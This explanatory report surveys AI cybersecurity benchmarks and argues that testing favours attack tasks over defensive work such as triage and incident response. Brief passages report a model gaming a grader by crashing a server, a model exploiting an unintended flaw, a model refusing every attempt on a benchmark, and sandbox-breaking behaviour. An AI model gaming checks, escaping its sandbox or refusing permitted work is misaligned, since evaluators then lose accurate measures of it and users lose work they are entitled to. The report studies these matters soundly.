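# Uneven benchmark coverage of offensive and defensive security tasks

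## Attack work, defence work and how AI is tested on them

A security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system attacks or defends computers. Most of these benchmarks test attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes the usual practice as measuring peak offensive ability under generous budgets. Typical tasks are finding flaws in software, writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a way in), and solving capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds that most research on AI security agents is also offensive or centred on vulnerabilities, and describes several important defensive tasks as "much less mature". Trend lines and forecasts about AI and hacking come mainly from the attack tests. What those results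 mean for defenders depends on what attack and defence work each involve.

### One intrusion from both sides

In a hypothetical attack on a company with a few hundred staff, an accountant types her password into a fake login page. That night the attacker logs in with it, looks through the shared drives and finds a maintenance script that contains the password of a backup account. The backup account gives access to a file server that lacks a year-old security update. The attacker uses the unpatched flaw to gain administrator rights and copies out the customer database over the next three nights. Moving from machine to machine inside a network like this is called lateral movement. Each of the attacker's steps has a clear test of success, such as whether a password works or whether the attacker ends up with the database.

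The defenders see log entries. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, and an incident as one that endangers information or systems without lawful authority or breaks security rules. The accountant's night-time login is an event. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles alerts, has to work out whether it is part of an incident while also dealing with a great many harmless logins.

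Detection engineering, the writing and upkeep of rules that flag hostile behaviour in logs, determines whether anybody looks at the login. A rule might raise an alert when an account logs in from a new country and then opens dozens of folders within the hour. A rule that is too loose gives the team too many false alarms, and one that is too strict misses real attacks. Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning until false positives and false negatives fall to "acceptable levels", which leaves each organisation to decide what it can accept.

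Triage means deciding which of the rules' alerts are real and which need attention first. Because staff are limited, Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is and how far the attacker seems to have got, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

Some intrusions raise no alert. An intruder who copies files through a legitimate backup account, for example, may go unnoticed because copying files is close to the account's normal use. Threat hunting means searching the logs for intruders that no alert has flagged. In this case, a hunter might check which backup accounts logged in from an office laptop for the first time this month.

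Once the team knows it has an intruder, incident response begins. The responders reconstruct the order of events and the root cause, disable both accounts, isolate the file server, and restore what the attacker changed. They also have to decide whether to remove the attacker at once, which gets the business running sooner, or to watch for another day, which may reveal a third stolen account. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing this case by case, and they note that recovery from a modern incident often takes weeks or months.

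Two kinds of preventive work would have made the intrusion harder. Patching, in this case installing the year-old update, would have closed the route to administrator rights. Secure refactoring restructures working code to remove a whole class of weakness without changing what the code does. The company's programmers would move the passwords from every maintenance script to a protected store, where the scripts would fetch them, and the backups would run as before.

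### A map of defensive work

Many organisations use the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) for a fuller picture of defence. It sorts the outcomes a defender should want into 22 categories, grouped under six functions.

| Function | What it covers | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and responsibility for cybersecurity risk | Settling in advance who may shut down a server at night |
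| Identify | Knowledge of the organisation's systems and their weaknesses | Knowing that the file server exists and lacks an update |
| Protect | Safeguards such as access control, backups, software maintenance and secure development | Patching the server, refactoring the scripts |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Detection rules, threat hunting, a first look at alerts |
| Respond | Action on a detected incident | Triage of incident reports, investigation, disabling the accounts |
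| Recover | Restoring the affected systems and operations | Checking the backups, then restoring from them |

The NIST framework specifies outcomes but not methods, so everyday names for security tasks match it only loosely. Triage falls under two functions, with the sifting of suspicious events under Detect and the triage of incident reports under Respond. Secure refactoring has no entry of its own, and the closest match is an outcome under Protect about secure software development practices.

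NIST also cautions that the order and size of the functions imply nothing about their importance, so an even spread of benchmarks across the six would be an arbitrary target. The functions are more useful for finding gaps in coverage. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* reports that agents built for SOC work mostly gather and summarise evidence and stop short of containing an intrusion and recovering from it. This leaves the later part of Respond and nearly all of Recover thinly covered. The survey also lists governance-heavy tasks among the less mature areas. There is official interest in AI for defence, however. NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile makes AI-enabled cyber defence one of three focus areas, separate from thwarting AI-enabled attacks.

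### Why finding vulnerabilities belongs to both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and attackers and defenders do the same technical work to find one. NIST counts this work as defence because one of the outcomes under its Identify function is that an organisation finds, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its own systems. An attacker wants the same information about those systems.

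Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four stages of an attack. An agent finds a vulnerability, reproduces it with an input that triggers it, exploits it to run unauthorised code, and then reaches some goal such as stealing data. Software maintainers need the first two stages as much as attackers do, because a file that reliably crashes the program is good proof that the bug is real. After that, the maintainer writes a patch while the attacker writes an exploit. Attack and defence still overlap at this point, since organisations hire people to exploit their systems to learn which flaws matter, and attackers study published patches to work out what the flaw was and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

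"Offensive" and "defensive" describe a task and its scoring as much as the skill behind it. An offensive task ends in breaking into or taking control of a target system. A defensive task prevents, detects, investigates or repairs an intrusion. A test's format is a poor guide to which kind of task it contains. CTF sets often include forensics puzzles that require an investigator's skills but award points only for finding a flag, and Splunk, a maker of log-search software, has packaged purely defensive investigations as a competition. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that researchers typically sort benchmarks into offensive, defensive and general, and the need for a "general" category is a sign that the other two overlap. Any count of the imbalance depends on whether vulnerability discovery is classed as offensive or defensive.

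The overlap also supports an argument for deliberately testing offensive ability. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that measuring this ability thoroughly is the essential first step both to understanding the risk and to improving defence. That is plausible for finding and fixing flaws, but less obviously true of triage or recovery, where defenders start from logs, have to keep a business running, and don't need to write exploits.

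### What a benchmark consists of

A security benchmark has five parts: a target, a goal, a set of tools, a budget and an oracle, which automatically checks whether the attempt succeeded. The paired experiment by Kassianik and colleagues shows all five. They ran one offensive and one defensive test with the same agent software and changed only the tools.

The offensive test was Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the agent could run shell commands and Python programs to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable sandboxed system. The grader compared the agent's answer with that string. The defensive test used recorded logs from version 1 of Boss of the SOC, the Splunk competition. The agent had to answer 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware attack, using log searches and a limited number of outside lookups. The grader compared each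 answer with the official one and deducted points for hints. In most runs, both tests had a budget of $2.10 per attempt, and an attempt that exceeded it failed.

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the tests set the same limits on spending, time and steps. On Cybench, the cheap model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of challenges with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) sets the cap at $3 per attempt, and some tests limit hours or the number of steps.

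Tests vary more in their oracles, the means of deciding whether an attempt succeeded, than in their budgets. Attack tests have natural oracles. According to Yan, the usual ones are a flag that only a working exploit can reach, or a forced crash when a program touches memory that it shouldn't. Defensive work often lacks such a clear oracle. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents investigate a compromised system and write a report, which a language model judges against a list of checkpoints. A triage test must also contain innocent material, or a model that called everything an attack would get full marks, so the test set in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) mixes benign files and events with hostile ones.

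Any oracle can be fooled by a solution that exploits a gap in the scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST calls this grader gaming, and one of its examples is a model that crashes a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Impossible tasks have the opposite effect, making models look weaker than they are. *Inspect Cyber*, the UK AI Security Institute's free software package for building such tests, promotes checking that every task is solvable.

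Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. According to Yan, when Cybench was new, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of its tasks without help. Kassianik and colleagues measured 94.1% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The step limits and agent software differed, so part of the rise may come from the set-up, but the remaining gap amounts to little more than two of the 39 challenges. Better models therefore have almost no room to score higher, and if scores levelled off near the maximum, that would not show whether progress had stopped.

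Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores. Splunk published the first Boss of the SOC data in 2017, and write-ups of the answers have circulated since. Kassianik and colleagues therefore asked models the same questions without logs or tools. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with full access and 50.0% from the question text alone. On the question text alone, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. The researchers regard these results as consistent with contamination, though the results do not show how the answers got into the models.

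CAISI's related term, solution contamination, is broader and also covers a model that looks up a walkthrough during the test. One remedy for leaked training data is to use only tasks that date from after a model's training data ends. Yan describes a benchmark of thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) whose makers did this for a subset of 20 contracts. The best model still succeeded on 13 of them, so contamination can inflate a score without accounting for all of it.

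### Scores, capabilities and effects

Discussions of AI and hacking often fail to distinguish between test scores, capabilities, and effects on real attacks or defences. A score measures how one model did on particular tasks with particular software, limits and permissions. A capability is what the model could do across tasks of that kind. An effect is a change in what happens to real organisations.

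A model's benchmark score can differ greatly from its capability. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, and they do not interpret the score as a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% between two sets of runs. OpenAI had verified the testers' account in between, but Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to that. Results also depend on the agent software used with the model. Yan cites a test on 40 simulated company networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical data in 3 networks with the best earlier agent software and in 37 with a purpose-built system. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, and a high score is better evidence of ability only if the tester has dealt with contamination.

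Even a clean score covers only a sample of tasks. A NIST statistical report uses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate "generalized accuracy" and its uncertainty. The estimate can only be as broad as the tasks behind it, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) points out that evaluations in offensive security often emphasise completing benchmarks in curated settings.

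The step from capability to real-world effect is longer still, and benchmarks are the wrong tool for measuring it. CAISI's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective. Kassianik and colleagues present their defensive result as a finding about how to design tests and make no final claim about readiness for a working SOC. A capable model's effect depends on whether attackers adopt it, whether companies give it access to their alert queues, and whether someone acts on what it reports. For defenders, one effect worth measuring would be earlier detection. Nelson and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may be more obvious late in an attack, when the damage may also be much larger. At the invented company, an analyst who noticed the attack on the first night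 instead of the fourth would save the customer database.

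## How many benchmarks cover each kind of work

Counting is a reasonable way to check whether AI testing favours attack, but the answer depends heavily on whether the count is of benchmarks or tasks. Attack benchmarks outnumber defensive ones by three or four to one, but the two sides have almost equal numbers of tasks, mainly because a single defensive benchmark contains hundreds of questions. All the security tests that OpenAI reported for its flagship model in September 2026 cover attack or flaw-finding.

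### One survey's list, counted two ways

The 2026 survey *LLM agents security duality* lists eleven benchmarks that test AI agents on security work. It classes seven as offence, two as defence and two as both. It also gives the best result for most of them, all from older models, mostly GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Survey's class | What the agent does | Size | Best result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
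| PentestGPT | Offence | Sub-tasks of a penetration test, a break-in that the target's owner has ordered | 182 | None |
| Cybench | Offence | CTF challenges | 40 | 22.5% |
| HackSynth | Offence | CTF challenges | 200 | 40.0% |
| AutoPenBench | Offence | Penetration tests, some artificial and some realistic | 33 | 64% |
| CVE-Bench | Offence | Attacks on web applications with known flaws | 40 | 10% |
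| NYU CTF Bench | Offence | CTF challenges | 200 | 4.91% |
| 3CB | Offence | Techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods | 15 | 73% |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Defence | Questions about attacks recorded in cloud logs | 589 | 62% |
| CFA-Bench | Defence | Forensic analysis of network traffic and logs | 20 | 23.5% |
| Phuong and colleagues | Both | CTF challenges, practice break-ins, vulnerability detection | No total | 29.6% of 81 tasks |
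| CyberSecEval 4 | Both | Nine kinds of test, from simulated attacks to threat intelligence | No total | None |

The benchmarks contain 710 offensive tasks and 609 defensive ones, but 589 of the defensive tasks come from ExCyTIn-Bench. The tasks aren't equivalent either, since an ExCyTIn-Bench task is one question about a shared collection of 57 log tables, whereas a CVE-Bench task requires a working attack on a real flaw. The totals mostly reflect how finely each benchmark divides its material, so the number of benchmarks is a better guide to breadth.

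The survey's classes are mostly right if an offensive task is one that ends in a break-in. PentestGPT and AutoPenBench fit that definition because they reward the agent for getting in, even though organisations order penetration tests to improve their defences. ExCyTIn-Bench is labelled "threat intelligence", but "investigation" would fit better because the agent works from records of simulated attacks. The survey places the evaluation by Phuong and colleagues under both offence and defence, which is doubtful. Its security tasks are CTF challenges, practice break-ins and vulnerability detection, and a defender would also do only vulnerability detection. Moving it to offence makes the count eight offensive benchmarks and two defensive, with only CyberSecEval 4 under both.

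The ratio also depends on which benchmarks the surveyors included. They concentrated on work published from 2022 to 2025, and their list lacks both the newer exploitation tests that developers now favour and newer defensive tests such as *SecRespond*, so three or four to one is a rough figure. The surveyors themselves say only that fewer benchmarks address defence than attack.

Coverage of defensive work is narrow. Both defensive benchmarks on the list test what an agent can work out from evidence of an attack. Neither requires it to write a detection rule, rank a queue of alerts, isolate a server, restore a system or refactor insecure code. The survey lists mean time to detect and mean time to respond among the measures for defensive work, but it reports only success rates for these two benchmarks.

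Researchers test other kinds of defensive agent too, usually on their own set-ups. The survey describes a system by Hmimou and colleagues that combines log analysis, email checks and scans of internet addresses, and that cut false positives by 41.3%. It also describes a framework by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that disrupted attacking AI agents with a 90% success rate. These results are evidence that the systems work to some degree, but they are hard to compare with one another or with a later model's results because there is no common set of tasks for testing them.

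### A suite that mixes both sides

Some suites aim to test attack and defence together. The broadest is probably *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), built at the robot-security company Alias Robotics. It combines other benchmarks in five categories: CTF challenges, contests in which agents attack each other while defending their own services, cyber ranges (simulated networks), knowledge questions, and the handling of personal data.

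The great majority of CAIBench's items are knowledge questions. They come from SecEval, which has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, CyberMetric, which has about 10,000, and two parts of CTIBench, which have 2,500 in total. The four CTF sets have 117 challenges in total. Many of the questions cover defenders' concerns, such as phishing emails and threat intelligence, so counting items could make CAIBench look largely defensive.

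Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models scored around 70% on security knowledge questions but succeeded in only 20–40% of attack-and-defence scenarios and 22% of challenges on robots. They conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend. If that is right, adding more multiple-choice questions about defence does little to fill the gap in tests of defensive ability.

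CAIBench does include hands-on defensive work. Agents in its contests have to patch their own services and keep them running, and its cyber ranges give practice in incident response. But CAIBench also contains challenges from Cybench and AutoPenBench, so a census that lists all three as separate benchmarks would count some tests twice and overstate the variety of offensive testing. The challenge counts also differ between sources. CAIBench includes 38 from Cybench and 29 from AutoPenBench, the survey lists 40 and 33, and Kassianik and colleagues used 39 from Cybench.

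### How attack tests fill up

Offensive benchmarks are older and more numerous than defensive ones, and most of the early ones were sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. InterCode-CTF let models write and run code in an interactive environment. NYU CTF Bench raised the number of challenges to about 200, and the best result the survey reports on it is GPT-4's 4.91%. Cybench was smaller but added an objective measure of difficulty, the time the first human solvers took on each challenge.

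Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench challenge in a single attempt, according to the blogger harshitrathod's (2026) breakdown of the model's system card from April 2026. A system card is the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Kassianik and colleagues measured 94.1% for GPT-5.5, so such high scores are unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's set-up.

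CVE-Bench was designed to be more realistic, with 40 tasks drawn from serious flaws in a US government database. The agent attempts each one either as a "zero-day", with no advance knowledge of the flaw, or as a "one-day", with a public description of it. An automatic grader checks for nine standard kinds of attack. The best result in the survey is 10%, from GPT-4o with five tries per task. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, because its models had saturated the benchmark.

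OpenAI dropped its internal CTF set at the same time and for the same reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If these were the same challenges, they went from hard to too easy to be useful in about a year.

Saturation also hides differences between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the gap was barely visible until newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared.

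Both of those tests cover a later stage of an attack than their predecessors did. The older CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI offered to about 30 selected partners, scored 85.6% on it. The same model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, where it must turn a flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic describes ExploitGym as a follow-on to CyberGym. Four academic institutions built it, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models already score high on the older attack tests.

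### What developers report when they release a model

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* shows which assessments of cybersecurity ability one developer chose for a new flagship model. It contains eleven, not counting three tests that OpenAI retired (CVE-Bench, the internal CTF set and VulnLMP). OpenAI ran eight of the eleven, and the security company Irregular ran three. Most of the figures below come from the card, but the scores for ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and the newer ExploitBench set come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

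| Assessment | What the model must do | Size | GPT-6 Astra's result | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser | 41 | 100% | Attack |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with recently disclosed flaws | – | 39.0% | Attack |
| ExploitGym | Build an exploit from a flaw and an input that triggers it | 869 | 42.4% | Attack |
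| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 183 | 85.4% | Shared |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 262 | 88.0% in one try | Shared |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that which OpenAI uses internally | 22 | 45.5% | Attack |
| Browser assessment | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser | 1 target | Succeeded | Attack |
| Operating-system assessment | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened system | 1 target | Succeeded | Attack |
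| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 226 | 86 solved | Attack |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks | 10 | 9 solved at least once | Attack |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | Exploitation, simulated network attacks and evasion | 22 | 20 solved | Attack |

Nine of the eleven benchmarks test offensive skills. The other two, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench, measure skills that both attackers and defenders use. None covers triage, detection, incident response or secure refactoring. SRE-Bench comes closest, because some of its programs involve removing malware, which incident responders do.

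Some other work in the card could also count as defensive. After the browser and operating-system assessments, OpenAI asked the model to write vulnerability reports and patches, and passed the findings to the maintainers. This was useful, but OpenAI did not score it. The card also has a long section on attempts to manipulate the model through hostile instructions hidden in web pages or documents. Those tests measure how well the model withstands an attack on itself, not whether it could help a security team spot an intruder.

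The attack tests overlap a good deal. All the tasks in ExploitBench involve V8, as do 181 of the 869 in ExploitGym and some in SEC-Bench Pro. The eleven assessments are therefore not fully independent measures of the model's ability, and they are weighted towards V8, the browser engine that researchers have studied most closely.

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different scoring rules. ExploitBench has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, where the program runs whatever the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. It earns full credit if any attempt achieves full code execution, and otherwise earns credit for each checkpoint it reached. ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must retrieve a freshly generated flag by running code on a remote machine, and a second AI system must confirm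 that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through a different, publicly known flaw that it recalled in the same engine. OpenAI's engineers built the June–August version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. The drop from 100% to 39.0% probably overstates the effect of contamination, because the newer score is also much stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes it as the share of attempts that reached code execution, whereas the original score took the best of five attempts and gave partial credit.

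Irregular's FrontierCyber leaves the most room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. SRE-Bench appears in an OpenAI card for the first time here, but it already leaves little room for higher scores, since GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of its challenges when allowed four tries.

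Judging by their summaries, Anthropic's releases lean the same way. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 as examples of its cyber evaluations. The list may not be complete, so it cannot support a total like the one for OpenAI. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 names no tests but reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. In November, Anthropic presented a benchmark for rediscovering known vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Finding vulnerabilities is shared work that directly benefits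 maintainers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to find and fix bugs.

More surprisingly, the pattern holds for GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers specifically to defenders and released first to selected security companies, corporate security teams and other trusted defenders. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, and had a 40.3% rate of finding vulnerabilities without access to source code. Another figure measures whether the model stays within its permitted bounds. A corporate security team that mostly handles alerts would learn almost nothing from these numbers about whether the model could help with that work.

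Government testers have a similar emphasis. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers a new cyber range in which the model has to find and exploit an unintended route into a company network.

The main reason for this selection is probably the documents' purpose. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model crosses the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Assessing either condition requires attack tests, and a triage score would have no bearing on the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that inform the Critical assessment under one heading in its table of contents and additional, informational ones under another. A defensive test would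 fit under the second heading.

Release documents are a biased sample of all testing because they show which risks a developer had to rule out. A company could well run defensive tests for its security customers and leave them out of a system card. Release documents still matter more than any other list of tests, because developers have access to new models before anybody else and publish results for each one. A test included in them gets a score for every generation of models.

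### Too few tests, or too few repeats

Offensive and defensive benchmarks differ most clearly in how often they are rerun on new models. Published ExploitGym scores, all from a few months of 2026, cover GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, several Claude models, and both GPT-5.5-Cyber and its preview version. OpenAI ran the June–August version of ExploitBench on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and again in November on GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 53.5% according to Infobae. For the defensive benchmarks ExCyTIn-Bench and CFA-Bench, the best result in the survey is from GPT-4o, a model several generations old. Other teams may have run them since, but neither is among OpenAI's eleven tests.

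Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 31.5% on the June–August set, while noze reports 39.0%. A change in the software or the scoring between the two releases could explain the difference. Mixing figures from the two sources would therefore misstate the improvement between the two models. On Infobae's figures alone, the score rose by 22 percentage points.

Irregular's results for the same step differ from OpenAI's. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads them as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's set concentrates on browser flaws and Irregular's covers a wider range of targets. This comparison is possible only because both organisations gave successive models the same kind of test, which no two organisations have yet done for alert triage.

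Attack tests also get regular maintenance. While preparing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro could not always trace a crash to the right source file, which limited the maximum score. OpenAI improved the grader and reported the fix to the benchmark's maintainer. For ExploitGym, it used an updated version that keeps the test environment offline, which makes cheating harder. A defensive benchmark that appears only in the paper introducing it has no heavy user with a reason to find such faults.

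The survey comes close to the same diagnosis in its general discussion of benchmarks. It calls for testing across successive model updates, arguing that only this can separate real robustness from overfitting to a benchmark. It does not apply the point to defence in particular, though defence is where such testing is most clearly missing.

None of the survey's eleven benchmarks covers writing detection rules, restoring systems or refactoring insecure code, so a shortage of repeats cannot be the whole explanation. For these tasks, somebody has to build a common test first. Investigation and forensics already have usable tests, and the obvious next step is to run them on each new model. Triage is in between, with recent test sets such as the one in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* but no established series of scores.

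Where tests exist, cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to running them. Under the usual spending cap in the experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, a full pass through the defensive questions costs at most about $65 if each question counts as one attempt, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

New test material is harder to get for defensive benchmarks than for offensive ones. Software vendors and researchers constantly disclose new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI could replace ExploitBench's contaminated tasks with three months' worth of new ones. A defensive test needs new intrusion logs that include the surrounding harmless activity, and victims have good reasons to keep such logs private. The logs in the Kassianik experiment are public, and the scores on them already show signs of contamination. Running that test on every new model would be a cheap way to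 produce a trend line, but part of any rise in scores could come from models having memorized more of the answers.

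## Three views of what the imbalance means

Few people who work on AI and security deny that attack tests outnumber defensive ones, but the field disagrees about whether that is a fault. Security vendors and some researchers think the imbalance gives a misleading picture of what AI can do for a security team. Government testers and AI developers put attack first because they want early warning of danger, and one group of academics wants even more attack tests than there are now. RAND, a US research institute, and the organisers of contests between AI agents doubt that separate tests of attack and defence can show which side is gaining, however many of each there are. Some people hold parts of more than one of these views.

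### The case that the imbalance misleads

CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects and stops intrusions, makes this case most fully in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). The paper starts from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way in and accounted for 31% of breaches. The rest began in other ways, such as stolen passwords, phishing, or the abuse of a trusted relationship. A benchmark that covers only finding and exploiting flaws therefore misses how most breaches start.

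CrowdStrike adds that much of a defender's work begins after the break-in. The longer triage and investigation take, the more time the intruder has to move between machines and gain privileges, and the more damage the attack can do. In its view, tests should cover the tasks that take up most of a security team's time.

CrowdStrike gives two reasons for the imbalance. The first is that flaw-finding is easy to score, because a vulnerability either exists or it doesn't. The second is "agenda capture", its term for benchmarks reflecting the research priorities of the people who make them. OpenAI's choice of tests for GPT-6 Astra fits that description, since most of them bear on the company's own "Critical" threshold. But "capture" is a loaded word for a developer that measures what its safety rules require. CrowdStrike also complains of saturation and contamination, but these affect all kinds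 of public benchmarks, including defensive ones.

The 69% figure is good evidence that exploitation benchmarks cover a minority of entry routes, but it does not support any particular share of defensive tests. It sorts breaches by how they began, and an intruder who enters with a phished password may still need to exploit a flaw later, as the attacker at the invented company did to gain administrator rights on the file server. Some attack tests also go beyond software flaws and have agents reuse passwords and move through simulated networks. Phishing and impersonation are themselves attacks, so a shortage of tests for them is a gap in both offensive and defensive testing.

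Ambuj Kumar, the founder of Simbian, a startup that sells AI agents for security operations, makes a different argument, that defence is a separate skill from attack and a harder one. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, he says that an attacker has a clear target while a defender has at best partial trails. A model may find a vulnerability in an application, he says, and still get confused when it has to detect somebody else exploiting it. If he is right, it is a mistake for a company to use a model as an analyst because of its hacking scores.

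Kumar's evidence is the threat-hunting test in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Kumar, Chona and Kozlov, 2026), which no model passed. He told The Indian Express that the same models were better than most humans at attacking. In both interviews, however, he bases that claim on Anthropic's statements about its own models. Showing that the same models excel at attacking but fail at threat hunting would require matched tests of both skills.

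Kassianik and colleagues, who have no obvious product to sell and whose paper names no employer, reach a similar conclusion, calling the usual attack tests "useful but incomplete". A working security team pays for every search and lookup, so a model's best result on a generous budget is a poor guide to its value to that team. Their own runs support this view, because extra spending helped more reliably on attack tasks than on defensive ones.

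Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, a paper that came out of an academic workshop, that current benchmarks focus "almost exclusively" on attack or on whether an agent resists manipulation. That is a little too strong, given the defensive benchmarks that already exist. The researchers most want a test of whether an agent is both effective at security work and safe to deploy. An agent might find the right vulnerability but introduce new ones in the code it writes along the way, and a test that checks only the answer would miss this.

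A structural argument also supports the case. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, point out that a working exploit does not show that an agent can make software safe. Their example is a file server that builds file paths from whatever a user types, which lets an outsider read files beyond the shared folder. An attacker needs only one piece of code with this fault, while the defender has to find and fix every such piece without turning off downloads, which are the server's purpose. Skill at attack and skill at defence can therefore differ even when they involve the same code and the same kind of flaw.

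Filling the gap may take more than a few extra tests. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) argues that several benchmarks for single defensive tasks do not together test incident response. Separately built benchmarks don't reproduce how the tasks depend on one another in a real incident. What the team isolates depends on what its investigators found, and an early mistake spoils the later steps.

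#### Who benefits from this view

CrowdStrike and Simbian would both gain if customers accepted their arguments. CrowdStrike wants evaluations to fit each customer's threats and to use real telemetry, the logs and event records that defenders examine. It says AI labs lack the operational threat intelligence it collects from thousands of customer environments, and that it is "positioned to define how AI should be measured". Less than four weeks later, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a research lab whose main input is that data, which its chief executive called a "data moat". According to SiliconANGLE, the company's AI chief then reported that its models had a 29% higher detection rate than leading alternatives in CrowdStrike's own evaluations. The charge of agenda capture applies at least as well to these tests as to OpenAI's.

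Simbian also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It announced that models fail at defence unless they have a "sophisticated harness", meaning the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools and context. It sells products of this kind, and says it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems. Simbian does not explain in the announcement how it measured that figure, so readers cannot compare it with the benchmark scores. Both companies could still be right, since they see a lot of defensive work and the researchers who agree with them don't share their commercial interest.

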